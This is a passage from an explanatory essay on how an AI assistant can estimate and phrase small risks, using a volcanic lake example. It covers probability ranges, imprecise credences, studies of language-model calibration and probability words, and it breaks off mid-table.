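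The false confidence theorem generalises the satellite problem. Under mild technical conditions, it applies to any method that turns data into an ordinary probability distribution over an unknown quantity. Whatever the true value is, there is some false claim to which the method will give at least 99% probability in at least 95% of data sets. The same holds for any other percentages below 100%. Carmichael and Williams (2018) explain why in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*. The proof uses a small interval around the true value. The claim that the value lies outside this interval is false, but if the interval is small enough, the method will nearly always give the claim a probability close to 100%.

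Some of the false claims covered by the theorem matter in practice, such as "these satellites will not collide," though Carmichael and Williams accept that the mere existence of such claims is no cause for alarm. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* illustrates why the theorem can seem harmless by comparing it to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole and remarking that, before the shot, anyone would have bet on the bullet landing outside it.

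Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, simulated two satellites passing 1.99 units apart, where any distance under 2 counted as a collision. The noisier the data, the higher the probability of a miss that the standard Bayesian calculation gave, on average. Cunen and colleagues attribute this to combining a vague prior (the distribution assumed before seeing the data) with distance, which is not a linear function of position. They proposed a different method, which wrongly gave more than 95% confidence in a miss in only 5% of data sets. Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021), in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, replied that this method fails on other claims. When the true distance was 2, it tended to give high confidence to the false claim that the distance was below 1.5 or above 2.5.

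Bayesians have a good reply to the satellite paradox. Most pairs of satellites never collide, so a low probability is right for a pair we know almost nothing about, and it can be perfectly calibrated over all such pairs. It looks wrong only to someone who already knows that this particular pair will collide, just as a good forecast can look far too high to someone who examines only the rare events. A Bayesian also doesn't gain confidence by adding noise to a good measurement, because they can still use the good measurement.

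This reply depends on having a realistic prior, and the standard calculation lacks one. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, show that it implicitly treats every miss distance and direction on an infinite plane as equally likely, which amounts to being nearly certain in advance that there will be no collision. A prior fitted to past encounters would be better, but their attempt fitted the data so badly that they suspected a mistake in their implementation. *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities* (2015), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, similarly argues that priors meant to contain no information tend to produce conclusions that are too strong, and that adding real information weakens those conclusions. Martin (2016), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*,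 also says that anyone with genuine prior information should use it, but focuses on the many problems where scientists have none.

Even when low probabilities are well calibrated, acting only above a threshold can miss most of the dangerous cases. Morris and colleagues calculated that the usual 0.01% threshold would catch 71% of direct hits by tracked objects on the Terra satellite, but only 39% on the Fermi space telescope. A more cautious rule is to move a satellite whenever the 95% error region touches the collision circle, but Hejduk and colleagues found in a test on about 11,000 close approaches that this would require six to ten times as many manoeuvres. They recommend treating diluted probabilities like any others, partly because satellites already face far more debris that nobody can track.

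Doubt about an argument or a measurement can therefore raise or lower an estimate, because it moves the estimate toward what one would have said without that argument or measurement. Suppose a probe reading suggests that the user's lake is full of gas, and a reliable probe would justify raising the estimate from 0.04% to 5%. If the probe turns out to give random readings, the estimate should return to 0.04%, even though the assistant now knows less than it thought it did.

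### Should there be a minimum probability?

Some people avoid these calculations with a floor, such as "never say below 1%". There is something to be said for it. People and models make mistakes they can't foresee, and few can tell from intuition whether an event has a chance of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. Understating a deadly risk may also do more harm than overstating it. (Limits on extreme forecasts can protect a tournament score too, which is a separate purpose.)

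But a floor has the same defect as giving 50% to every unsettled claim, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims can total more than 100%. The next deadly gas release can come from only one of the 500 lakes, and 1% for each would total 500%. At most 100 mutually exclusive claims can each have a 1% chance, but a lottery with a million tickets has a million such claims, one for each ticket. Ord and colleagues also cite lotteries, crediting Eliezer Yudkowsky with the example. They say people could not run lotteries if they were unable to predict probabilities below one in a million.

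The chance of a surprise must be divided among the outcomes it could produce. This applies even to a lake, which a defender of the floor could argue might hold surprises, whereas lotteries are unusually well understood. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone has rigged a lottery to make one of its million tickets win. A player who has no idea which ticket it is should divide that 1% equally among them, so each ticket's chance of winning stays at one in a million. The full 1% would apply to a particular ticket only if any rigging were sure to favour that ticket.

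A floor on estimates is meant to cover surprises like the unprecedented disaster at Lake Monoun in 1984. An assistant asked in 1983 about an arbitrary volcanic lake should have allowed for dangers that science had not yet discovered. But even with hindsight, the right estimate for that lake would have been about 0.04% on the stipulated record, far below a 1% floor.

*The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* criticises the thought that, since one knows little about a subject, "it would be overconfident to say this probability is less than 10%". It objects that "uncertainty is not evidence". That is right about setting a minimum probability, but uncertainty about an argument can still justify raising the estimate by a definite amount.

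A floor just above zero avoids most of these objections, since it only keeps the assistant from calling an event impossible. It also barely changes an estimate of 0.04%.

### Naming the error

An assistant can test any upward adjustment by asking how exactly the estimate could be wrong and what that would do to the risk:

1. Name an error specific enough that someone could check for it.
2. Make sure the starting estimate does not already include it.
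3. Estimate the chance of the error, using the record of similar errors if there is one.
4. Estimate the event's probability if the error is real, again by counting comparable cases.
5. Subtract the starting estimate from that probability, multiply by the chance of the error, and add the result to the starting estimate.

The possible change in the lake's gas supply has already raised the estimate to 0.09%. It may also be that people would have noticed releases at only half the lakes, which would double the rate to 0.08%. If there is a 30% chance of this, it adds 0.012 percentage points. A 1% chance that the assistant has slipped a decimal place and the rate is 0.4% adds less than 0.004 percentage points. Together these two doubts raise the estimate only from 0.09% to about 0.1%.

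Some sources of error can't be named in advance, just as Kelvin couldn't have named radioactive heating. The assistant can still allow for them as a group by asking how often similar estimates have been wrong, and by how much. It should make this allowance only once, even if it can express the same doubt in several ways.

Before answering 5%, the assistant can also apply the test in reverse and ask what would have to be true of the lake for that figure to be right. Deep water nearly saturated with gas might justify it, and a survey could detect this. Without a survey, the assistant can give that possibility only as much weight as evidence from other lakes supports.

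## A range, a single number, or both

The assistant's estimate for the lake is now about 0.1% over the next ten years. That figure would look the same if it came from thousands of years of careful records. A range such as "1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100" can show how little evidence supports the estimate, but a range can mean several things, and the user can't tell which from the numbers alone.

### What a range can mean

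An assistant that gives this range for the lake might mean any of the following:

- Lakes that look the same to the assistant differ in their true rates of release, and most of those rates lie within the range.
- The evidence rules out every probability outside the range but gives no reason to prefer one inside it.
- If someone surveyed the lake, the assistant's new estimate would probably fall within the range.

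If the range describes the true rates of similar lakes, the assistant can estimate how common each rate is. This gives it a probability distribution, whose average is its point estimate. A range of equally acceptable opinions has no such average, because the opinions have no assigned weights. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes using such a range as keeping a set of plausible distributions instead of selecting one mixture of them, and cites the statistician Peter Walley's 1991 work.

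The range of later estimates depends on what evidence is likely to arrive. A survey of the deep water could change the estimate a lot, whereas another satellite photograph might hardly change it. Suppose the survey has a 2% chance of finding a dangerous amount of gas, which would raise the estimate to 4%. Otherwise, the estimate would fall to 0.02%. The average of the later estimates is 0.02 × 4% + 0.98 × 0.02%, or about 0.1%, the same as the present estimate. The two have to match, because an assistant that expected the survey to raise its estimate on average should raise the estimate now.

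A few extra words can settle the meaning, such as "I'd expect nine in ten lakes like this one to fall in this range".

### The same average with a different spread

Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a probability with a Beta distribution. It has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which work roughly like counts of past events and non-events, and its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). Beta(10, 9,990) is what one might believe after seeing ten releases in 10,000 lake-decades. Beta(0.1, 99.9) has the same mean but far less behind it, as if from a tenth of a release in 100 lake-decades. (Nobody can observe a tenth of a release, but the formula allows it as a way to express a weak opinion.)

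| | Beta(10, 9,990) | Beta(0.1, 99.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Standard deviation | 0.03% | 0.31% |
| Fair price of a ticket that pays $1,000 if gas is released this decade | $1 | $1 |
| Chance that the lake's true rate is above 1% per decade | almost zero | 2.4% |
| New estimate after one release | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| Expected deaths that a perfect survey would prevent | almost zero | 0.4 |

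The ticket costs the same in both columns because the chance of a release is the average of the possible rates, and the averages are equal. The spread of the rates makes no difference to a single bet like this one, but it does matter for a ticket that pays only if the lake releases gas in both of the next two decades. The chance of that is about 1 in a million under the narrow distribution and 11 in a million under the wide one, where a first release would suggest that the lake is one of the dangerous ones.

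The last row uses the village from the first section, where a release would kill 1,000 people and the authorities would move everyone if the risk passed 1%. At 0.1%, the villagers stay, and the expected number of deaths is one. Suppose a survey could reveal the lake's true rate. Under the narrow distribution, the rate is almost certainly close to 0.1%, so the survey would change nothing. Under the wide one, rates above 1% are unlikely but account for about 41% of the total risk, so moving the village if the survey found such a rate would prevent about 0.4 expected deaths. The authorities can decide whether to move the village now from the point estimate alone, but they need the spread to decide whether to pay for a survey.

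### The dispute over single numbers

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence for it. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it adds weight either way. The two Beta distributions give a release the same probability with very different weights. Someone can have a single number for the probability and keep track of its weight separately, so Keynes's distinction doesn't prove that a rational person's probability must be a range.

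Some philosophers, among them James M. Joyce, go further and argue that weak evidence calls for imprecise probabilities. Applied to the lake, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A belief should be no more definite than the evidence for it.
2. The evidence about the lake does not favour 0.1% over, say, 0.08% or 0.2%.
3. Someone whose probability is exactly 0.1% must regard a release as just as likely as winning a fair raffle with 1,000 tickets. If both paid the same prize, adding one cent to the prize for a release would be enough to make them prefer that bet.
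4. Nothing in the evidence supports so fine a comparison, so the belief should be a set of probabilities.

*The Credence Assumption* quotes the mathematician Kevin Van Horn as saying that giving every belief a single number implies that any two claims can be compared for plausibility.

Walley interpreted imprecise probabilities as buying and selling prices. Someone with the range "1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100" would buy a ticket that pays $1,000 if the event happens for up to one cent, and sell it for $10 or more. At any price in between, they could reasonably do neither.

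One objection to giving a range is that its ends are exact too, and the evidence gives no more reason to choose 1 in 100,000 over 1 in 90,000 as the lower end than to choose 0.1% over 0.08% as a single number. Another is that a person can give a single number while being unsure which number the evidence supports, and this seems to reflect the weakness of the evidence just as well.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, attacks ranges through the decisions they permit. The argument uses two bets offered one after the other, which can be adapted to the lake:

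- Bet A wins $2 if there is no release and loses $998 if there is one.
- Bet B loses $1 if there is no release and wins $999 if there is one.

Anyone who takes both bets gains $1 whether or not there is a release. Bet A has a positive expected value if the chance of a release is below 0.2%, and bet B does if the chance is above 0.1%. Any probability meets at least one of these conditions, so a person who uses a single number will take at least one bet. For a person who uses the range, the expected value of bet A lies anywhere from −$8 to $1.99, and that of bet B from −$0.99 to $9. Neither bet is clearly good, so this person may refuse both and give up a guaranteed $1.

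From cases like this, Elga argues as follows:

1. A perfectly rational person who cares only about money, and knows that both bets are coming, will not refuse both.
2. If rational people can have imprecise probabilities, some rule must connect those probabilities to their choices.
3. No plausible rule does this while ruling out the refusal of both bets.
4. So perfectly rational people have sharp probabilities, meaning single numbers.

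The third premise is the hardest to defend. People could follow a rule of acting on the midpoint of the range, but then the range works much like a single number. They could also follow a rule against refusing bet B after refusing bet A. But a bet they have already refused can no longer win or lose them anything, so it's hard to see why it should affect the next choice.

Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend a different rule against Elga. Under this rule, people choose the option whose lowest expected value across the range is highest. Someone who considered each bet alone would refuse both, because their lowest expected values are −$8 and −$0.99, while refusing guarantees $0. But someone who knows that both bets are coming also knows that they will take bet B once they hold bet A, because the two together guarantee $1. Taking bet A is therefore better than refusing it. The drawback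 is that the rule uses only one end of the range to evaluate each option, so a villager who followed it would treat the lake as a 1% risk however implausible that figure was.

Other replies question Elga's account of imprecise belief or of rational choice. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, hold that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable series of decisions. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, compares an imprecise probability to a vague word. There may be no exact fact about someone's probability for the lake, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. On one version of this idea, refusing both bets is definitely a mistake, because every exact value the vague probability could be given favours at least one of them, but there is no definite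 fact about which bet to take. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp* points out that the theory of sharp probabilities also has serious difficulties representing agnosticism.

An assistant can answer the user without settling this dispute. If the authorities would move the village at 0.5%, the range alone is consistent with either decision, and they still have to choose. The best estimate helps them choose, and the range shows how much a survey might change that estimate. Philosophers on both sides could accept an answer that included the estimate and the range, though they would disagree about what the range describes.

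### Three midpoints for one range

A bare range also leaves readers to find its middle, and a range as wide as the lake's has more than one possible middle. It covers three orders of magnitude: 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Suppose the three are equally plausible, and the probability is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each.

| Middle of the range | Calculation | Result | Expected deaths among 1,000 villagers |
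|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric midpoint | √(0.001% × 1%) | 0.03% | 0.3 |
| Mean | (1% − 0.001%)/ln(1,000) | 0.14% | 1.4 |
| Arithmetic midpoint | (0.001% + 1%)/2 | 0.5% | 5 |

The geometric midpoint divides the possible rates into two equally plausible halves, but it is too low as a point estimate. The chance of a release is the mean of the possible rates, weighted by plausibility, and the mean is higher because the rates above the midpoint exceed it by far more than the rates below fall short of it. A reader who averages the two ends of the range gets 0.5%, which is three and a half times the mean and sixteen times the geometric midpoint.

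The top order of magnitude accounts for 90% of the mean, so the assistant should choose the upper end of the range most carefully. If it raised that end from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, still treating every order of magnitude as equally plausible, the mean would rise from 0.14% to 1.1%. If it instead lowered the bottom end to 1 in a million, the mean would fall only to 0.11%. An assistant that widens a range to seem modest can therefore multiply the implied risk without intending to.

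We only assumed that the three orders of magnitude are equally plausible, and the counts from other lakes suggest a slightly lower figure. Giving the top order of magnitude a weight of 22% and each of the others 39% lowers the mean to 0.1%, which matches the earlier estimate. The assistant could then say "about 1 in 1,000, though anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 is plausible", so the reader would not have to guess the central estimate.

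The range "0% to 50%" would be almost useless for the lake, because it fits a coin toss or the chance of rain tomorrow equally well and so doesn't show that a release is rare. A reader who took the midpoint would get 25%, which is 250 times the best estimate. Yet an assistant that gave this range for all 500 lakes would have perfect coverage, assuming that no lake's true rate is above 50%.

For that reason, researchers also score ranges on their width. The Winkler interval score for a 90% range is its width, plus 20 times the distance from the range to the true value if that value falls outside. Lower scores are better. If the lake's true rate were 2%, the range "0% to 50%" would include it and score 50, while "0.001% to 1%" would miss it by one percentage point but still get a better score of about 21. On a logarithmic scale, any range that starts at zero is infinitely wide.

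### How far to trust a model's range

The ranges language models give have usually been too narrow. In ForecastBench-Sim, ranges that should have contained 90% of outcomes contained between 22% and 77% of them. Tests on other kinds of question have found similar shortfalls.

Order-of-magnitude questions are the most similar to the lake example. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) used 500 of them from Science Olympiad contests, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, to test small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. These models are now well behind the best. Their 99% confidence ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time. Asking for more confidence hardly helped. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% confidence and 64% when it asked for 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that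 the models act as if they had access to only part of their own distribution, with the tails missing.

Newer models with access to news did better. For *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) gave 11 models a search tool and 1,000 questions about future quantities, such as the size of the 2025 silver deficit. The models' 90% ranges contained the answer between 61.5% and 79.1% of the time. When the prompt didn't name a confidence level, coverage fell from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. A user who asks only for "a range" may therefore get a narrower one than a user who asks for a 90% range.

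Coverage was worse when the questions were about statistics instead of forecasts. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked 11 models 400 questions about health, personality and jobs, and the models' 95% ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. More reasoning did not consistently improve the results. On a US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18% and the true median was 40%, so in this case the errors were away from 50%.

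Coverage also varies widely with the subject. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) reports 95% ranges for the strength of statistical relationships in several data sets. Claude's ranges contained all ten values in a diabetes data set but only four of ten in a breast cancer one. Ten values give only a rough estimate of coverage, but the results show that good coverage on one subject does not guarantee it on another.

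Even recent models have this problem when they have data to analyse. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave 12 AI agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, invented data sets and tools to analyse them. The agents' 95% ranges for the effect of one variable on another contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. In three quarters of the misses, the range was centred near the true effect but was too narrow to include it.

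A model's range would still be useful if it were wider when the estimate was worse. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and Andreas tested this by asking six models for probability distributions over 178 statistics, such as the average weight of US adults with certain medical conditions. The models' estimates were about as accurate as estimates based on a random sample of five people or companies. Wider distributions tended to come with larger errors for the health statistics, but not reliably for company funding or salaries.

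None of these tests asked for a range around a very small probability. The closest test would be to ask for such ranges for rare events in a simulated world, then compare them with how often the events occur when the simulation is rerun. Epstein et al. and Hobor et al. both corrected their models' coverage by measuring errors on questions with known answers and using those errors to widen the other ranges, a method called conformal prediction. Doing this for the lake would require a set of similar lakes with known release rates, which nobody has.

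### Greater capability and the upper tail

More capable models gave better ranges in several of these tests. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found an exception for quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly reverse. They generated 50 artificial epidemics, showed about 30 models the first 60 steps of each and asked for a distribution of new cases up to 210 steps ahead. In every epidemic, a public health intervention later brought the cases down.

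The more capable models gave worse distributions, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy. In a control test with steady growth and the same kind of crash, the correlation was +0.61. The more capable models detected the accelerating growth and extended it, which pushed the upper ends of their ranges far above what happened. A comparison of four versions of Llama 3.1 suggests that both greater size and post-training made the problem worse, although the study could not separate the effect of preference training from that of other post-training.

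Mentioning that a reversal was possible didn't always improve the forecast. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, it noted that a currency reform could stop the inflation, then continued "But following the trend...". Its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in US measles records. This and the ForecastBench-Sim finding that models' upper limits for measles were usually too low can both be true, because the two studies measured errors differently. ForecastBench-Sim counted how often the real number exceeded the limit, while Merrill and colleagues used a score that adds up the sizes of the errors, so a few very large overestimates can outweigh many small underestimates. They also found the pattern in COVID-19 cases, house prices and hyperinflation, but they chose those three subjects because a reversal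 had occurred, so those results don't show how common the problem is.

The scoring rule affected which models looked best. More capable models had better Brier scores on yes-or-no questions about the Freeciv games. But they did worse than less capable models at the longest horizons when they forecast quantities in the same games and were scored on the whole distribution. A good record on yes-or-no forecasts is therefore weak evidence that a model's ranges are good.

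### Learning the spread from human forecasts

Training on outcomes alone can't teach a model how wide its range should be. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, illustrate this with Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2), which have the same mean of 60% but different widths. Whether or not the event happens, both distributions receive the same penalty, because the score for a single outcome depends only on the mean.

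Dai and colleagues got the missing information from human forecasters. They trained a small model, the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, on 7,824 resolved questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket. It takes a question and another model's forecast and produces a distribution over the event's probability. They trained it on the outcomes and on how much human forecasts differed or, for Polymarket questions, how much the price moved.

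On 1,614 later questions, the calibrator improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125, though the human crowd did better, at 0.061. The spread of the calibrator's distributions also predicted the size of errors better than the confidence models stated in words.

The method may not suit the lake as well. The Metaculus data records human forecasts in 100 equal bins, so 0.04% and 0.9% fall into the same one. Dai and colleagues also kept both Beta parameters above 1 to prevent extreme predictions, which rules out a distribution like Beta(0.1, 99.9), although a mixture of several Betas could come close to it. People who know equally little about a lake may also give similar numbers, and their agreement would then be a poor sign of knowledge.

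### Separating likelihood from evidence

An assistant can also describe the evidence in words, next to the number. Van der Bles and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty, which concerns the fact or number itself and can be expressed as a range or a probability, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the underlying evidence.

Some organisations have formal rules for separating likelihood from confidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates its confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", according to the evidence and how well experts agree. It expresses likelihood on a separate scale, on which "exceptionally unlikely" means a probability of at most 1%. Under US intelligence standards, analysts should also separate the two and should not put both in the same sentence.

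Leaving out the quality of the evidence can have serious consequences. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons as part of its case for war. After the invasion, investigators found no active weapons of mass destruction. An official inquiry, the Butler Review, concluded that the dossier had not made the limits of the intelligence clear enough, although the secret assessments had included warnings. Van der Bles and colleagues report that a US Senate committee made a similar criticism of the American assessment.

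For the lake, a two-part answer might read: "The chance of a deadly release in the next ten years is about 1 in 1,000. The evidence for that figure is weak, because it comes from other lakes and nobody has sampled this one." The second sentence describes the evidence without changing the estimate. A shorter version, such as "very unlikely (low confidence)", is riskier because a reader could take "low confidence" to mean that a release is more likely than "very unlikely" suggests.

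It is much less certain that readers keep the two parts separate. In a 2019 review, van der Bles and colleagues found limited research on how people respond to statements about uncertain knowledge. Some evidence suggested that such statements don't necessarily put audiences off, but the effects varied with the person and the format. This is mildly encouraging about admitting ignorance, but it doesn't show that readers will keep the same estimate in mind after hearing that the evidence for it is weak.

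### When to give no number

Sometimes a number would do more harm than good, even with a range and a description of the evidence. If the question is too vague, the assistant should ask what the user means before estimating. "Is the lake dangerous?" could refer to gas, drowning or polluted water. In tests by Hobor and colleagues, most replies without a usable number were refusals to estimate or requests for clarification, which the researchers consider appropriate when a model really has little confidence.

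Some possibilities are too poorly defined for a numerical estimate. An assistant can estimate the chance of a gas release from a lake by comparing the lake with others, but it has no comparable cases for "something nobody has thought of". Van der Bles and colleagues note that it is hard to put a probability on such a "none of the above" category. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that numbers can imply precision, and that vague words can be an advantage when no precise probability is available.

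Some questions can't be answered from the available data, however long someone analyses it. Leban and colleagues included such questions, for which the correct response was to abstain. Models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones, so an assistant may well give a number when it should not.

In an emergency, a number can distract. If the user writes that animals are dying beside the lake, the average risk of volcanic lakes no longer applies, and the assistant should first tell them to get to higher ground and to warn the authorities.

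Deep ignorance alone is not a good reason to withhold a number. If the assistant refuses to estimate the risk from the lake, the user still has to decide whether to worry, and may guess "fifty-fifty" or rely on memories of Lake Nyos. When the assistant can't defend a best estimate, it may still be able to give a limit. The record of the other lakes, for example, shows that the average risk is far below 10% per decade.

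## Percentages, odds and words

The assistant's estimate for the lake is about 0.1% over the next ten years, and its range runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. It still has to put these figures into a reply, using percentages, a phrase like "1 in 1,000", or words such as "very unlikely". Changing the format can change people's numbers even when the evidence stays the same, in one case by a factor of several hundred thousand. (People often call "1 in 1,000" odds, though strictly it is a probability. For rare events the difference is negligible.)

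### Writing "50" to mean "no idea"

By the late 1990s, several surveys had asked people to estimate the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. A suspicious number of them answered 50. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999) traced these answers to the open-ended format, which let people write any number. When people had a scale with explicit options instead, the cluster at 50 disappeared. Apparently some had written "50" to mean "fifty-fifty", as in "I have no idea".

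A few people who answer 50% to mean "I don't know" can badly distort an average. Suppose 100 villagers estimate the risk from the lake, and 90 write 0.1% while the other ten write 50% because they don't know. The average is 5.09%, but the median, the middle answer when all are sorted by size, is 0.1%.

The result shows that the response format led people to answer 50%. Their answers on the explicit scale may still have been inaccurate, since they knew no more about cancer than before and a printed scale can itself influence answers.

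### 5% or 1 in 15 million

The Forecasting Research Institute saw a much larger effect in surveys connected with its Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament. Eighty-nine superforecasters and 80 experts took part in the tournament in 2022, estimating the chances of global catastrophes and trying to persuade one another. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either group's estimates.

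The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Then they filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Risk by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | Ratio |
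|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The medians fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. In the follow-up, the typical respondent rated human extinction as less likely than a given baby becoming president. But the median for extinction caused by AI stayed at a similar fraction of the median for extinction overall, 40% in one format and 50% in the other. People seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how the two risks compared, but almost no idea how large either one was.

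Because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, nobody can say which change mattered more. One commenter on the announcement suspected the examples mattered more, and 1 in 15 million is close to the figure in the newborn president example. The commenter proposed a replication to separate the two effects. One group would see the rare examples as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%, and another would see everyday examples in the "1 in X" form, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6).

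The surveys also can't show which format is more accurate, because nobody knows the true chance of extinction. The lower figure isn't obviously better. At a rate of 1 in 15 million every 78 years, humanity would last more than a billion years on average, whereas mammal species typically last about a million. At 5% every 78 years, the average would be about 1,600 years, far less than humanity has already survived. That figure makes sense only if new dangers have made this century much riskier than earlier ones.

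An employee of the institute expected the change of format to have a smaller effect on experts, who mostly had views on the subject already, and on superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If the change lowered the superforecasters' 1% by a factor of only 1,000, the result would be 1 in 100,000.

People usually treat a tiny probability as zero but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), written with the institute. The institute planned to try comparisons, such as asking whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning, and to check forecasters' accuracy in simulated worlds. A reader suggested asking for the order of magnitude first (between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, say)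 and then narrowing it down.

These results are about people producing numbers, but the user asking about the lake is given one. An assistant can avoid much of the problem by working out its estimate from counts and then choosing the format. Two releases in 50,000 lake-years come to 0.04% per decade, whether the assistant writes "0.04%" or "1 in 2,500". A user can also ask for the estimate as a percentage and then, in a new conversation, as "1 in N". If the answers are 5% and 1 in 10,000, the assistant doesn't have a stable estimate.

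The format may also affect how readers see an estimate. One commenter on the announcement felt that 0.1% sounds like a low estimate and 1 in 1,000 like a high one. This is only one person's intuition, but it could help explain the surveys. If 1 in 1,000 already sounds high, someone who thinks a risk is very small will choose a far lower probability in the "1 in X" form than in percentages.

A drawback of "1 in N" is that a larger N means a smaller risk, which readers have to remember when comparing 1 in 25 with 1 in 5,000. If the user needs to compare several figures, the assistant can use the same denominator for all of them. For example, it can say that out of 100,000 lakes like this one, the best estimate is 100 releases in a decade, with a range from 1 to 1,000.

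### What models mean by "possible" and "unlikely"

Words avoid false precision, but the user then has to guess what probability the assistant means. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 language models to turn 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into whole numbers from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people.

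The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed with them closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most on "possible", which the models rated at about 51 on average and people at about 37. The human average describes few people, because some take "possible" to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%. The researchers' prompt may have contributed to the gap, since it described 50 as a coin flip and didn't specify an event.

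"It's possible that the lake will release gas" is a poor answer because it is true whenever the chance is above zero, and some readers will take it to mean something close to fifty-fifty. A similar confusion caused alarm in 2015, when the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified processed meat as a cause of cancer. Many people thought the classification described how much processed meat raises the risk, but it covered only whether the meat can cause cancer.

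Most models also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher probabilities than people do. If a model chooses words the way it reads them, it may call a risk "unlikely" when the risk is larger than the reader will assume. Petridis and colleagues found evidence, which they treat as only suggestive, that the upward shift was about two percentage points larger on average for these negative words than for "likely" and "probable".

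They also tested whether models interpret probability words consistently with how they use them. Each model chose a word for a given number and later converted that word back into a number. Most gave roughly the original number, though a few did no better than chance. For a risk as small as the lake's, whole-number percentages are too coarse even for a consistent model.

Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, summarises a study in *npj Complexity* that emphasises the differences more. The study also found agreement on extremes like "impossible", but wide gaps on words like "maybe". As an illustration, a model might use "likely" for an 80% chance when the reader assumes about 65%. The models' numbers often shifted when the prompt was in Chinese instead of English, and often became more rigid when the prompt used "she" instead of "he". Kejriwal warns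 that a doctor could make a bad decision if a model uses "unlikely" for much higher risks than the doctor would.

Choosing a word for a known probability is closer to what an assistant has to do. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models, most of them small, on this task. The models received sets of 100 sampled probabilities, each presented as another program's prediction of a flood or a severe allergic reaction to a drug. They chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

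The models usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same data again, but they did not reliably use stronger phrases for larger numbers. They were considerably worse at describing certainty than likelihood. Giving them the summary figures directly did not solve the problem, which suggests that they had trouble with the wording as well as the statistics.

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues call this agreement in order "calibration", though the word usually means something else. Their score also fell if a model left some phrases unused, which isn't always a mistake. They used no typical probability below 5%, so the study provides little direct evidence about the lake. But an assistant that can't reliably choose between "somewhat uncertain" and "highly uncertain" should instead explain why it is uncertain, for example by saying that nobody has sampled the water.

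### Words, numbers or both

Some organisations publish tables that fix the meaning of each probability word. In the table NATO's intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" means 10% to 40% and "highly unlikely" means less than 10%. Even a reader who knows the table learns little about a rare event from the phrase "highly unlikely", because it covers both 9% and 0.04%, which is 225 times smaller.

Most readers don't follow such tables. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, showed 1,202 people the NATO table and then an invented forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast gave the chance that half of them would die (or survive) as a word, a numerical range, or both. People then estimated the probability the analyst had in mind.

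| Format of the forecast | Best estimates inside the intended range | Best estimates within one point of 50% |
|---|---|---|
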